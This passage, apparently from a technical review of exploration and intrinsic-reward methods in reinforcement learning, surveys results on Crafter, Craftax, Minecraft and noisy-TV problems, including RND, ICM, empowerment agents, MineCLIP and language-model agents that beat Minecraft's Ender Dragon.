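Hafner calls the results without extrinsic reward encouraging, since RND made a wood pickaxe about eight times as often as random play and occasionally built a furnace. But RND made a pickaxe in only one episode in 40. It often got stuck after placing a table, going on to make a wood pickaxe in only 15% of those episodes, compared with 70% for DreamerV2.

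One possible reason is that RND computes novelty from the image. A new pickaxe adds only a small icon below the map, while walking to a new area changes most of the picture. An agent could therefore collect a lot of novelty reward by walking around without ever making a tool. Such an agent would look successful if it were measured by how much of the map it had seen.

The curious agents also neglected survival. RND drank water in half of its episodes but ate a cow in fewer than 1%, and it woke from sleep far less often than the random agent. A sleeping player discovers little, so a novelty bonus does little to reward sleep. RND unlocked 1.9 achievements per episode (the sum of its 22 success rates), fewer than the random agent's 2.3. Its score was higher only because the scoring gives extra weight to rare achievements. By the end of training, its return was 0.7, against 2.1 for random play.

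Hafner let the intrinsic return continue after death, as Burda and colleagues had done for Montezuma's Revenge. This may have made the problem worse, because it weakens an agent's reason to eat and rest. Hafner didn't test the agents with a return that stops at death.

The human figures come from 100 games played by five experts, who had the instructions and several hours of practice. The agents' success rates include their earliest episodes, before they had learned much, so the gap partly reflects how the benchmark calculates those rates. The hardest achievements were also hard for the experts, who collected a diamond in 12% of games and ate a plant in 8%. They unlocked all 22 achievements in five games.

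### Adults, children and agents

People explore even without a score, so they are a useful comparison for curious agents. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a video about the controls but were given no goals and saw no score. This version of Crafter had longer days than the original and left out five of the most advanced actions because they didn't fit on the controller.

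Two of the study's agents received only intrinsic rewards. NovelD received its usual bonus for entering unfamiliar states, while APT received a bonus for visiting states that differ from one another in a learned feature space. A third agent trained on Crafter's extrinsic reward, and a fourth acted at random. Each type of learning agent had 13 training runs of a million steps each.

Lidayan and colleagues then measured how far each player's behavior matched three objectives that researchers have proposed as explanations of curiosity:

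- **State entropy** is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time the player spent in state s. It is high when a player divides the time evenly among many states.
- **Information gain** measures how much new experience an episode adds. If a player has tried an action in a state N times, the accumulated information is log(1 + N). The first try adds 0.69 and the eleventh only 0.09. The study averaged these gains over all the actions in an episode.
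- **Empowerment** measures how much control the player's actions give over what happens next. For each state it is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If nothing the player does makes a difference, it is zero, even if the results are random. The study added up the values for all states, using only what each player had experienced.

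Lidayan and colleagues made states comparable between worlds by reducing each state to what the player was facing, what the player carried and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. They ignored actions that only moved the player.

Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain did not track success in the same way. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. Because entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off while empowerment kept rising, they propose that an agent might seek variety early on and control later.

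Adults did better than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of progress, including achievements and the share of the map visited, and better than children on every measure except breadth. The agent with extrinsic reward matched adults in achievements per episode, but agents needed more than 100 times as much play as people to reach similar results. Children had as much information gain as adults and more than any agent, but NovelD and the agent with extrinsic reward had higher empowerment than children. APT had lower entropy than the other trained agents, although its bonus was meant to increase entropy. The bonus rewarded variety in APT's own learned features, which may not have matched what matters in the game.

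These correlations don't show that people seek entropy or empowerment. A state includes the player's possessions, so anyone who makes a new tool automatically reaches new states and gains new things to do. Part of the link with achievements is therefore built into the measures. Most of the players also had experience with video games, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, so they already knew what tools like the pickaxe do. Lidayan and colleagues also found that children who more often spoke their goals aloud unlocked more achievements, but that result is based on only ten children.

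### Rewarding control and open futures

Two 2026 methods got further without extrinsic reward, using Craftax-Classic, a fast copy of Crafter. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward an agent for being in situations whose future is hard to foresee. Their method, C-TeC, learns features φ for the current state and action and ψ for a later state. Training brings the two close together when the later state really followed in the same episode and pushes them apart when it came from elsewhere. The bonus is the remaining distance:

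r_int = ‖φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ψ(s_later)‖

C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, ICM and E3B on Craftax-Classic, and more than ETD on the original Crafter. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that ETD's reward depends on how far the agent is from where it has been, while C-TeC's depends on what a state could lead to. In a separate noisy-TV test, noise didn't affect C-TeC's performance. Random images don't help identify which states belong to the same episode, so training doesn't push the features to encode them.

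In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek empowerment directly. Their method, SEE, uses two policies. The first learns many skills, each with its own label. A classifier then predicts a skill's label from the states before and after it runs. If the predictions are accurate, the skills lead to clearly different results, so the agent has a lot of control from the starting state. The second policy receives this estimate of control as its reward and learns to reach states from which many skills have distinct results.

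After a billion steps, SEE unlocked seven to eight of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for C-TeC. Agents gathered materials, made tools and fought zombies. Early in training, one walled itself in with plants and tables when enemies appeared at night. Unlike RND's bonus in the original tests, empowerment gives the agent a direct reason to survive, because a dead player has no control. But Ji and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

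For SEE, Ji and colleagues measured control only over the player's inventory, because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to lower its own health on purpose. Many of Crafter's achievements involve collecting or making things, so this choice also points the agent towards them, much as counting messages does in MiniHack.

### Craftax: the bonuses bring no gain

In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run entirely on graphics processors, which made it about 250 times faster. On this version, Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent with extrinsic reward averaged 90% of the maximum return after a billion steps, which took under an hour on one graphics processor. SEE unlocked seven or eight achievements in the same number of steps, only about a third of the total, so intrinsic reward alone is still far behind.

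Because PPO had nearly solved Craftax-Classic, Matthews and colleagues also built a harder game, Craftax. It has nine floors, 65 achievements and 43 actions, with combat, magic and dungeons inspired by NetHack. The effects of potions change every episode, so a player has to work them out each time. One of the designers took about five hours to complete every achievement in one run.

At first, each achievement was worth 1 point. Agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons, so they learned to stay out. Matthews and colleagues then made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8 points, for a maximum of 226. The extrinsic reward thus partly serves as an exploration bonus, because it gives agents more points for going deeper.

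"Craftax: A Lightning-Fast Benchmark for Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning" compared plain PPO, PPO with memory, and PPO with an exploration bonus (RND, ICM or E3B), using ten runs of a billion steps each. None of the bonuses improved the return, and E3B reduced it significantly. Memory helped more than any bonus. All the agents learned most of the basic achievements and often entered the first dungeon, but they almost never reached the gnomish mines on the floor below. Extending the memory agent's training to 10 billion steps hardly helped. In runs of a million steps, all the methods did about equally well.

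*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of RND with five runs of a billion steps. It also varied the entropy bonus, a common addition to PPO that rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random, whether or not it visits varied states. The table gives the average return as a percentage of the maximum.

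| Agent | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31% | 11.66% |
| PPO with RND | 9.62% | 11.68% |

RND made almost no difference, while simply keeping the actions more random added about two percentage points.

Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax gives rewards often enough for an agent to learn without a bonus, and that adding one only distracts it. This fits the early game well. It could also explain why E3B did so well on MiniHack and so badly on Craftax, although both games create new maps. The MiniHack tasks give almost no reward until the agent reaches the goal. In Craftax, an agent that leaves to explore something different gives up points it could have earned.

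Frequent rewards can't fully explain why the bonuses failed deeper down, though. The agents almost never earned points in the gnomish mines, where a bonus should have helped. The mines are completely dark unless the player places torches, and their monsters are stronger. An agent that arrives unprepared is likely to die before it learns anything, however strongly a bonus attracts it. Matthews and colleagues didn't remove the rewards on the upper floors to test this.

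The list of achievements also made visible an effect that could not be seen in the total return. E3B was the best of the tested methods at eating a plant, which the agent with memory ignored. The E3B bonus led its agent to try something different, but this earned too little reward to raise the total return.

### What the achievements leave out

In the standard versions of both games, rewards are easy to find. Even random play unlocks about two achievements per episode in Crafter, whereas it rarely finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. A good return therefore doesn't show that an agent could explore without rewards. Withholding the points, as in Crafter's second benchmark, solves this problem only during training, because researchers still judge the agent by the designers' list of achievements. In a run of 50 million steps, Hafner saw DreamerV2 dig tunnels, build bridges and close itself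 into caves at night, none of which is on that list.

The games also contain little visual noise. Creatures move at random and Crafter's picture becomes grainy at night, but every scene is built from a small set of fixed tiles. Most Craftax experiments replace the picture with a list of symbols, which removes the grain. So an agent that would be distracted by rustling leaves or a television could still do well in both games.

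### The best results so far

None of the strongest recent results on either game relies on a novelty bonus. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it. On Craftax-Classic, the agent reached 69.7% of the maximum return after only a million steps, compared with 65.0% for human experts. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that even after 10 billion steps of training, a PPO agent collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes.

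On the full game, the best trained agents use a curriculum, a planned series of practice tasks. For *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that choose an achievement to practice, adjust the difficulty and start the agent with equipment and progress from earlier episodes. Reusing earlier progress resembles Go-Explore's return to saved states, except that the agent resumes in a newly generated world. After 2 billion steps, the agent averaged 46.7 points out of 226, compared with 41.9 for PPO with the same network and no curriculum. Zhu and colleagues cite a slightly higher score of 48.6 for DiCode, in which a large language model writes the practice levels.

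These agents still earn only about a fifth of the possible points. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), no algorithm trained on Craftax had got past the first four levels by February 2026. The totals can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues compared two curricula whose agents both averaged about 44 points. Agents trained on one killed a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained on the other did so in fewer than 2%.

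The highest score comes from GPT-6 Astra, a language model that never trained on the game. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) reports that it earned 51.4% of the maximum in a single trial episode. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 15.8% over five episodes. Neither model received an intrinsic reward, but both had the game's instructions, a written memory of plans and landmarks, and advice for each floor.

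## Minecraft: exploration with and without intrinsic reward

Crafter reduces Minecraft's survival and tool-making to a small two-dimensional map. Minecraft has a far larger world and a first-person view, and researchers have rarely tested novelty bonuses in it. Agents first reached diamonds by imitating human players or by collecting rewards for each step along the way. The language models that beat the game in 2026 started with knowledge of how to play it.

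### The route to a diamond

Minecraft builds each world from a random seed and generates more land as the player walks. An agent that plays from the screen sees only what is in front of it. The game has no score, so researchers have to choose a goal for the agent, and many have used collecting a diamond.

The route to a diamond is a longer version of Crafter's, from hitting a tree for wood to making the iron pickaxe that can mine the diamond. It takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American.

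Even the first log is hard to get by chance. Breaking it by hand takes about three seconds of continuous attacking, or 60 actions in a row, without looking away. An agent that kept attacking with 90% probability at each action would complete all 60 about once in 550 attempts. It also has to find a tree, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* that an agent exploring at random may never get near one, and so earn no reward for collecting wood.

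### New scenery is cheap

A player in Minecraft walks about 4.3 blocks per second. An agent walking in a straight line for 20 minutes would cross about 500 squares of land, each ten blocks wide. The route to a diamond involves only about a dozen new kinds of item. If each new square and each new kind of item were worth one point, the agent would score about 40 times as many points by walking as by getting the diamond.

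A bonus computed from the screen could make this worse, since new tools barely change the picture, as in Crafter. Diamonds also lie deep underground, where most views show the same grey stone, so a visual bonus may favor coastlines and forests over the tunnels that lead to diamonds. A Minecraft agent can always walk further, whereas an agent in Montezuma's Revenge eventually runs out of rooms it can reach without a key.

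RND's bonus might instead collapse early, as it often did in NetHack, and then provide little guidance.

Direct tests of these predictions are scarce. ICM and RND, the usual baselines in other games, hardly appear in published Minecraft experiments. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, came closest to a standard novelty bonus, but based it on items instead of images. Their agent had to obtain whichever item it was asked for, and received a bonus for each item new to the current episode. The bonus improved performance, and it helped more when limited to items the agent could not yet obtain reliably. This version combines episodic novelty with a record of what the agent has already learned. Counting items avoids rewarding the agent for new scenery, but it also builds in knowledge of what matters in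 the game.

### Paying an agent to cover ground

Yuan and colleagues built Plan4MC, an agent with a separate skill for exploring the world to find what it needs. One policy picks where to go next based on where the agent has been, and its reward depends on how many ten-by-ten-block squares the agent covers. A second policy moves the agent there and is rewarded for getting closer. When the agent's sensors detect the target, such as a cow, the agent walks up to it and another skill takes over.

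This reward resembles the position counts that worked for navigation in MiniHack. It doesn't depend on how the landscape looks, and the same search policy works for any target. Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on 40 tasks in four groups, with 30 trials per task. The table compares the average success rates of Plan4MC, a version of it without the search skill, and MineAgent, an earlier agent trained with PPO.

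| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Animals and monsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineAgent | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Plan4MC without search skill | 18.7% | 9.7% | 24.3% | 17.0% |
| Plan4MC | 41.7% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 32.0% |

The search skill roughly doubled or tripled success on three groups of tasks but hardly helped with iron tasks. This may be because the skill explores only the surface, and iron is mostly underground. Since the comparison removes the whole skill, it measures the benefit of searching well, not the effect of the intrinsic reward alone.

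Plan4MC also avoided much of the difficulty of discovering how to make things. ChatGPT supplied a chart of which items each recipe requires, and the agent could craft an item with a single action. With this help, Plan4MC made an iron pickaxe after 7 million steps of training.

### Rewards learned from video

Plan4MC's other skills use a different intrinsic reward, which comes from MineCLIP, a model trained on videos of people playing. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP along with a large set of Minecraft tasks. MineCLIP estimates how well the agent's last 16 frames match a description such as "shear a sheep". Like Motif in NetHack, it gives the agent human knowledge about what progress looks like.

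The reward is

r_int = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of descriptions the model compares and P is the probability it gives to the right one. With ten descriptions, a probability of 0.6 earns 0.5, while a probability of 0.1, no better than a guess, earns nothing.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that MineCLIP gives similar rewards whenever the target is visible, whether it is close or far away. Their own model, CLIP4MC, gives higher rewards when the target looks larger. To achieve this, they deliberately mismatched some videos and descriptions during training. The chance of a mismatch was

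P_swap = 0.5 · max(0, 1 − a/τ)

where a is the share of the image that the target fills and τ is a threshold. A target at half the threshold size therefore leads to a mismatch 25% of the time. The model becomes less confident about distant targets, so its reward rises as the agent approaches.

The table shows success rates after a million steps, averaged over four runs. Jiang and colleagues also retrained MineCLIP on a cleaner set of videos, to separate the effect of better data from that of the new training method.

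| Task | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP with cleaner videos | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Fight a spider | 82.7% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4% | 63.6% | 70.4% |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

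CLIP4MC helped most with hunting, where the animal runs away and the agent has to keep chasing it. Hunting results varied widely between runs, but CLIP4MC had the highest average on all four animals.

The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the task reward alone, but other evidence suggests such an agent would do badly. Yuan and colleagues report that PPO failed to learn to milk a cow or shear a sheep from the task reward alone, even when the animal started within ten blocks.

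A reward learned from videos can also distract an agent. When Jiang and colleagues used the original MineCLIP to train an agent to hunt chickens, the agent tended to keep looking at the sky because the model gave that useless view a high score. They blame training videos whose narration did not match the picture. This wasn't the noisy-TV problem, because the sky was neither new nor unpredictable.

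These rewards work best once the target is in sight. In a separate test of five skills trained with intrinsic rewards, Yuan and colleagues found that starting closer to the target raised every skill's success rate, in one case from 0% to 44%. Plan4MC therefore also needs a search skill.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, tried to make distant targets more useful. Their method, LS-Imagine, zooms in on each part of the screen, as if the agent were walking towards it, and uses MineCLIP to score the resulting video. The scores form a map M of how relevant each part of the view is to the task. The bonus is

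r_int = (1/WH) · Σ M(w, h) · G(w, h)

where W and H are the width and height of the image and G gives more weight to its center. A tree in the middle of the screen therefore earns more than the same tree at the edge, which encourages the agent to turn towards it. LS-Imagine outperformed earlier agents on MineDojo tasks. It also uses a new world model that can skip ahead to the moment when the agent reaches the tree, so the bonus can't take all the credit.

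An agent can also learn from skilled play without any task reward. In *Learning from Visual Observation via Offline Pretrained State-to-Go Transformer*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 50,000 images of successful play for each of four tasks. The agent then received a higher reward the more its own sequence of images resembled the recordings, which is almost the opposite of a novelty bonus. It milked a cow nearly 25% of the time, compared with 5% for a method that rewards apparent progress through the recordings.

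### How agents reached diamonds

The agents that first collected diamonds did not use novelty bonuses either. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), released in 2022, learned from human players. According to Jiang and colleagues, VPT first trained an inverse model, the kind of model ICM uses to learn its features, on recordings that included players' key presses and mouse movements. It then used this model to infer which actions players had taken in 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to copy those actions.

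OpenAI improved this policy with reinforcement learning, using rewards for the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent collected diamonds in about 20% of ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent that received the same rewards but started from random behavior learned almost nothing. Imitation therefore replaced most of the exploration that the agent would otherwise have needed.

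DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without using recordings of human play. Like DreamerV2 on Crafter, it learns a model of the game. It received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. These milestones resemble Crafter's achievements, and the agent gets no reward for walking through new scenery.

Scientific American reports that DreamerV3 needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. The game restarted in a new world every 30 minutes, so nine days is about 430 games. The test made blocks break much faster than usual, which reduces the need to hold down the attack button. DreamerV3 showed that an agent can find diamonds without watching people play, but its designers had set rewards for the intermediate steps.

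Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, was the first agent to collect diamonds without practicing in the game. It learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play, then improved its policy inside that model. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of hour-long test games, but it had to play with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. Because the recordings came from people who already knew how to play, it did not have to discover that collecting wood is a step toward getting diamonds.

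None of these projects tested a novelty bonus in place of the recordings or milestones. Their results show that curiosity isn't necessary for finding diamonds, but it could still help.

### Four agents kill the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents had completed a much longer task (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). They started with nothing in a randomly generated world and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. To reach the dragon, a player must collect materials in a dangerous region called the Nether and then find an underground stronghold with a portal.

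The agents were language models that wrote programs to control their characters. They used Mineflayer, a software library that can carry out commands such as walking to a location or mining a block. After each program ran, the agent received a text report and wrote the next program. The agents planned together through the game's chat and kept shared notes.

The agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether within two hours. They then took more than six hours to bring back one of the materials they needed. Eyes of Ender are objects that fly towards the stronghold when thrown. To find it, an agent threw two of them from different places, calculated where their paths crossed, and came within 43 blocks of the stronghold's portal.

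The dragon took longer than everything before it. It killed the agents 69 times and kept recovering its health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars were healing the dragon. The team climbed the pillars by stacking dirt and destroyed all the crystals over the next few hours. The dragon died 39 minutes later.

The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes and used 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. The agents died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes for each character. When they died, they usually lost their items and some time but could keep playing. They sometimes jumped to their deaths on purpose to get home quickly, a shortcut that also works in Montezuma's Revenge.

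Faldor and colleagues estimate that model use until the dragon's death cost about $520 at introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. The full session, which included a fifth agent that watched for cheating and a day of activity after the win, cost about $810 at introductory prices. They describe only one run, so its success is little evidence of how often the agents would win.

### GPT-6 Astra plays from the screen

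In a 141-hour test, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Astra play in a more human way, through a computer's normal interface, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026). Astra built a partly automatic farm for one of the Nether materials needed to reach the dragon, and hunted monsters for another. It got further than any other AI system in the test.

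Then a Creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest holding Astra's best items and the bed where it respawned. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra did little except grow potatoes for several hours afterward, and at one point it mistook sugarcane for a Creeper. This shows that the model could carry out many steps of a plan and still fail to resume it after a large loss. Viewers saw the behavior as despair, but it isn't evidence of an emotion on its own.

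Astra's result isn't directly comparable to DeepMind's, because the tests used different models and Astra had no teammates. But Astra had to identify creatures from the picture, while Mineflayer reported them by name. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen remains much harder.

### How much exploration was left?

Human knowledge removed much of the need for exploration in DeepMind's run. Before the run, Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, including enough to plan the route to the dragon. The agents also had a web search tool, though their game programs never went online and their chat didn't mention any web sources.

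Mineflayer also made searching easier. It reported the exact blocks around a character, including those hidden behind solid rock. An agent could look up every iron ore within 16 blocks, while an agent playing from the screen would have had to dig to find them. A path-finding program then planned the route. Mineflayer also reported the dragon's internal state, which a human player cannot see.

Another team's agent, based on Claude Opus 5, had killed the dragon in September 2026 with even more help, in the form of 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, it took just under four hours and died once, on a harder difficulty setting than DeepMind used. The models differ, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. But this result suggests that many of the Gemini agents' 605 deaths came from the difficulty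 of writing reliable control programs on the spot, rather than the difficulty of discovering what to do.

The agents still had to find particular places in an unknown world and learn from failed attempts, and the dragon fight is the best example. Minecraft guides routinely explain that the crystals heal the dragon, so Gemini's training data probably included this fact. Yet the team spent hours in the dragon's world before acting on it. The agents had to work out which of the many facts available to them explained the failure, and they recorded what they learned in notes instead of updating a policy.

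Testing the agents in a version of Minecraft with changed recipes and unfamiliar monsters would show how much of their success depends on what they already know. It would also allow a fairer comparison with agents that explore for novelty.

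## Moving Atari methods to noisy and three-dimensional worlds

If a method that worked in Montezuma's Revenge failed in Minecraft, we couldn't tell which of the many differences between the games caused the failure. A clearer test keeps the method fixed and changes one property of the world. Researchers have done this most carefully with noise, which can almost immediately stop an agent that seeks prediction errors. Two fixes for this problem have worked in games and small mazes. Agents given a bonus for prediction error have also solved three-dimensional tasks on which earlier agents needed human demonstrations, but nobody appears to have tried the two fixes in three dimensions.

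### Curiosity without points

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that earns only a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive will get a high score.

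The curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with ICM's features and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, for example, curiosity can lead to points because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, while losing the game brings back a wall the agent has seen many times. But the agents did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. The study suggests that novelty and points often coincide because game designers guide players by showing them new things. This may not hold outside these games.

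The study also changed the world's appearance by moving agents trained on one level of Super Mario Bros. to another, still without points. Both ICM's features and random features helped on a second level with the same blue sky. On a night level with different colors, only ICM's features helped. Random features had seemed almost as good on Atari, where agents trained and played in the same game.

The test of noise used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees or do nothing. A PPO agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.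 The reward at the goal may have helped them leave the television.

The experimenters built this maze because they had not noticed the noisy-TV problem in the games themselves. Later experiments found it there too.

### What sticky actions do to prediction error

Sticky actions add noise to Atari without changing the picture. Suppose an agent near the edge of a room has just moved away from the exit and now presses the button that would take it through. With probability 0.25, the game repeats the old action and the agent stays in the room. Let D be the distance between the two possible next screens in feature space. The forward model's best prediction is the weighted average of the two, and its expected squared error is

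0.25 × 0.75 × D² ≈ 0.19D²

Training cannot reduce this error. In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so D is small. At the exit, the whole picture changes, so D is large. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can therefore get more reward by staying at the exit than by exploring the next room.

This explains why the forward-prediction agent of Burda and colleagues kept crossing between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. It behaved similarly in Pitfall and Private Eye, averaging 33 points in the latter compared with 8,666 for RND. In Venture the two bonuses did about equally well, with 1,712 points for forward prediction and 1,859 for RND. Sticky actions don't cause this problem for RND because both rooms soon become familiar, and its error is then small whichever one appears.

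### Subtracting the noise

One repair is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used a network with two outputs for each pixel: a prediction ŝ of its next value s, and an estimate σ̂² of how much that value will vary. The bonus is the average over all pixels of

(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

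where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The network learns both outputs by minimizing

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) · log σ̂²

A high σ̂² makes the first term smaller but the second larger, so the network is penalized for treating every error as noise. For a given average squared error, the best σ̂² is that error divided by λ. If a flickering pixel has an average squared error of 0.2 and both λ and η are 1, the best σ̂² is 0.2 and the pixel's average bonus falls to zero. In a new place, the network should still make errors that σ̂² does not yet account for, so exploring still earns a bonus.

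Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid mazes with four and six rooms. They simulated a noisy television by making an otherwise useless action fill about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Without the television, their agent and one with a plain prediction-error bonus explored about equally well. When it was added, the agent with the plain bonus visited far fewer places, while theirs was almost unaffected.

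They then added a similar action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with photographs from a standard image collection. ICM, RND and plain pixel prediction all did worse with this action, and the new method did best. Subtracting noise therefore protected the agent, but without the photographs, ICM and RND did better than the new method, which predicted raw pixels.

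Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2 in these two games, so lasting noise should reduce the agent's reward rather than add nothing to it. This could be a problem if the agent has to pass through a noisy place to get somewhere useful. The noise estimates may also be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent most needs them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove exactly the part of the error that comes from randomness.

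### A trap that raises the score

The Atari game Bank Heist has random events that can distract a curious agent, much as a noisy television would. The player drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, and the player can't predict exactly when the dynamite will explode. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed in videos of an earlier curious agent that it kept going in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite.

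The agent scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the car's coverage of the maze fell sharply as its score rose. After they added their noise estimate to ICM, the agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly. A study that tracked only points would have ranked the trapped agent higher, which may be one reason earlier experiments on games did not reveal the problem.

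### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

BYOL-Hindsight takes a different approach, which builds on the bonus in *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022). BYOL-Explore rewards an agent for errors in predicting learned features of the next few observations. These features come from a slowly changing copy of the agent's encoder, the network that turns observations into features. After each training step, each weight in the copy becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the current encoder's value, so an old value loses half its influence in about 69 steps. The copy's features are random at first and improve as the encoder learns what helps it predict the future. The same prediction error trains the features and rewards the agent.

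This bonus still rewards prediction error, so random outcomes can keep it high. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) explain their fix with the example of a bet on a hidden die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, which made the loss certain. A player who already knows the rules learns nothing from another bet, even though its outcome is unpredictable.

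BYOL-Hindsight has a network that looks at the current state xₜ, the action aₜ and the actual next state xₜ₊₁, and produces a vector z to represent the hidden die. Another network, f, then reconstructs the next state with z's help. The main part of the bonus is the remaining error:

r_int = ‖xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, aₜ, z)‖²

If z could contain anything, it would copy the next state, and the bonus would be zero everywhere. A third network is therefore trained to identify the state and action each z came from, while z is trained to make this impossible. z should then contain only the part of the outcome that the agent could not have predicted. At the edge of a room in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, z could record whether the game repeated the previous action. An agent that understands the game can then work out which room it will see, so it no longer earns a bonus for hovering at the exit.

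Jarrett and colleagues compared three bonuses in a small two-dimensional maze with four moving blocks, adding one kind of noise at a time. The agents had no extrinsic reward. The table summarizes three runs for each combination of bonus and noise.

| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passed all four blocks | Passed all four, then lost interest | Passed all four blocks |
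| Blocks move at random | Got little further than two | Passed all four | Passed all four |
| Random pixels on a quarter of frames | Did worse | Did worse | Passed all four, slightly later |
| Random pixels whenever the agent does nothing | Did nothing endlessly | Did much worse | Did as well as without noise |

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without points and only slightly more with them, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms with or without points. When sticky actions were turned off, the two methods found about the same number of rooms, so BYOL-Hindsight's correction for noise did not reduce exploration when that noise was absent. Jarrett and colleagues also reported gains over BYOL-Explore on most of the ten hardest Atari games, but from only one run per game.

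The BYOL-Hindsight experiments used sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.25, which reduces the error at the exit from 0.19D² to 0.09D² by the formula above. Even so, sticky actions lowered BYOL-Hindsight's average score by about 75%, although it found only about 25% fewer rooms. Badly timed jumps still kill the agent, even though a better bonus can stop noise from attracting it.

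Bank Heist again shows that score is a poor measure of exploration. In Jarrett and colleagues' tests, BYOL-Explore got stuck in the game's random events and scored badly, while BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found the opposite, with the trapped agent scoring higher. The two studies used different learners and features, and only the one that measured coverage directly could confirm which agent had explored more.

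### RND is not immune to noise

Randomness does RND little harm when it produces familiar screens. For example, if blocks move at random around a small maze, the predictor soon learns all the likely arrangements.

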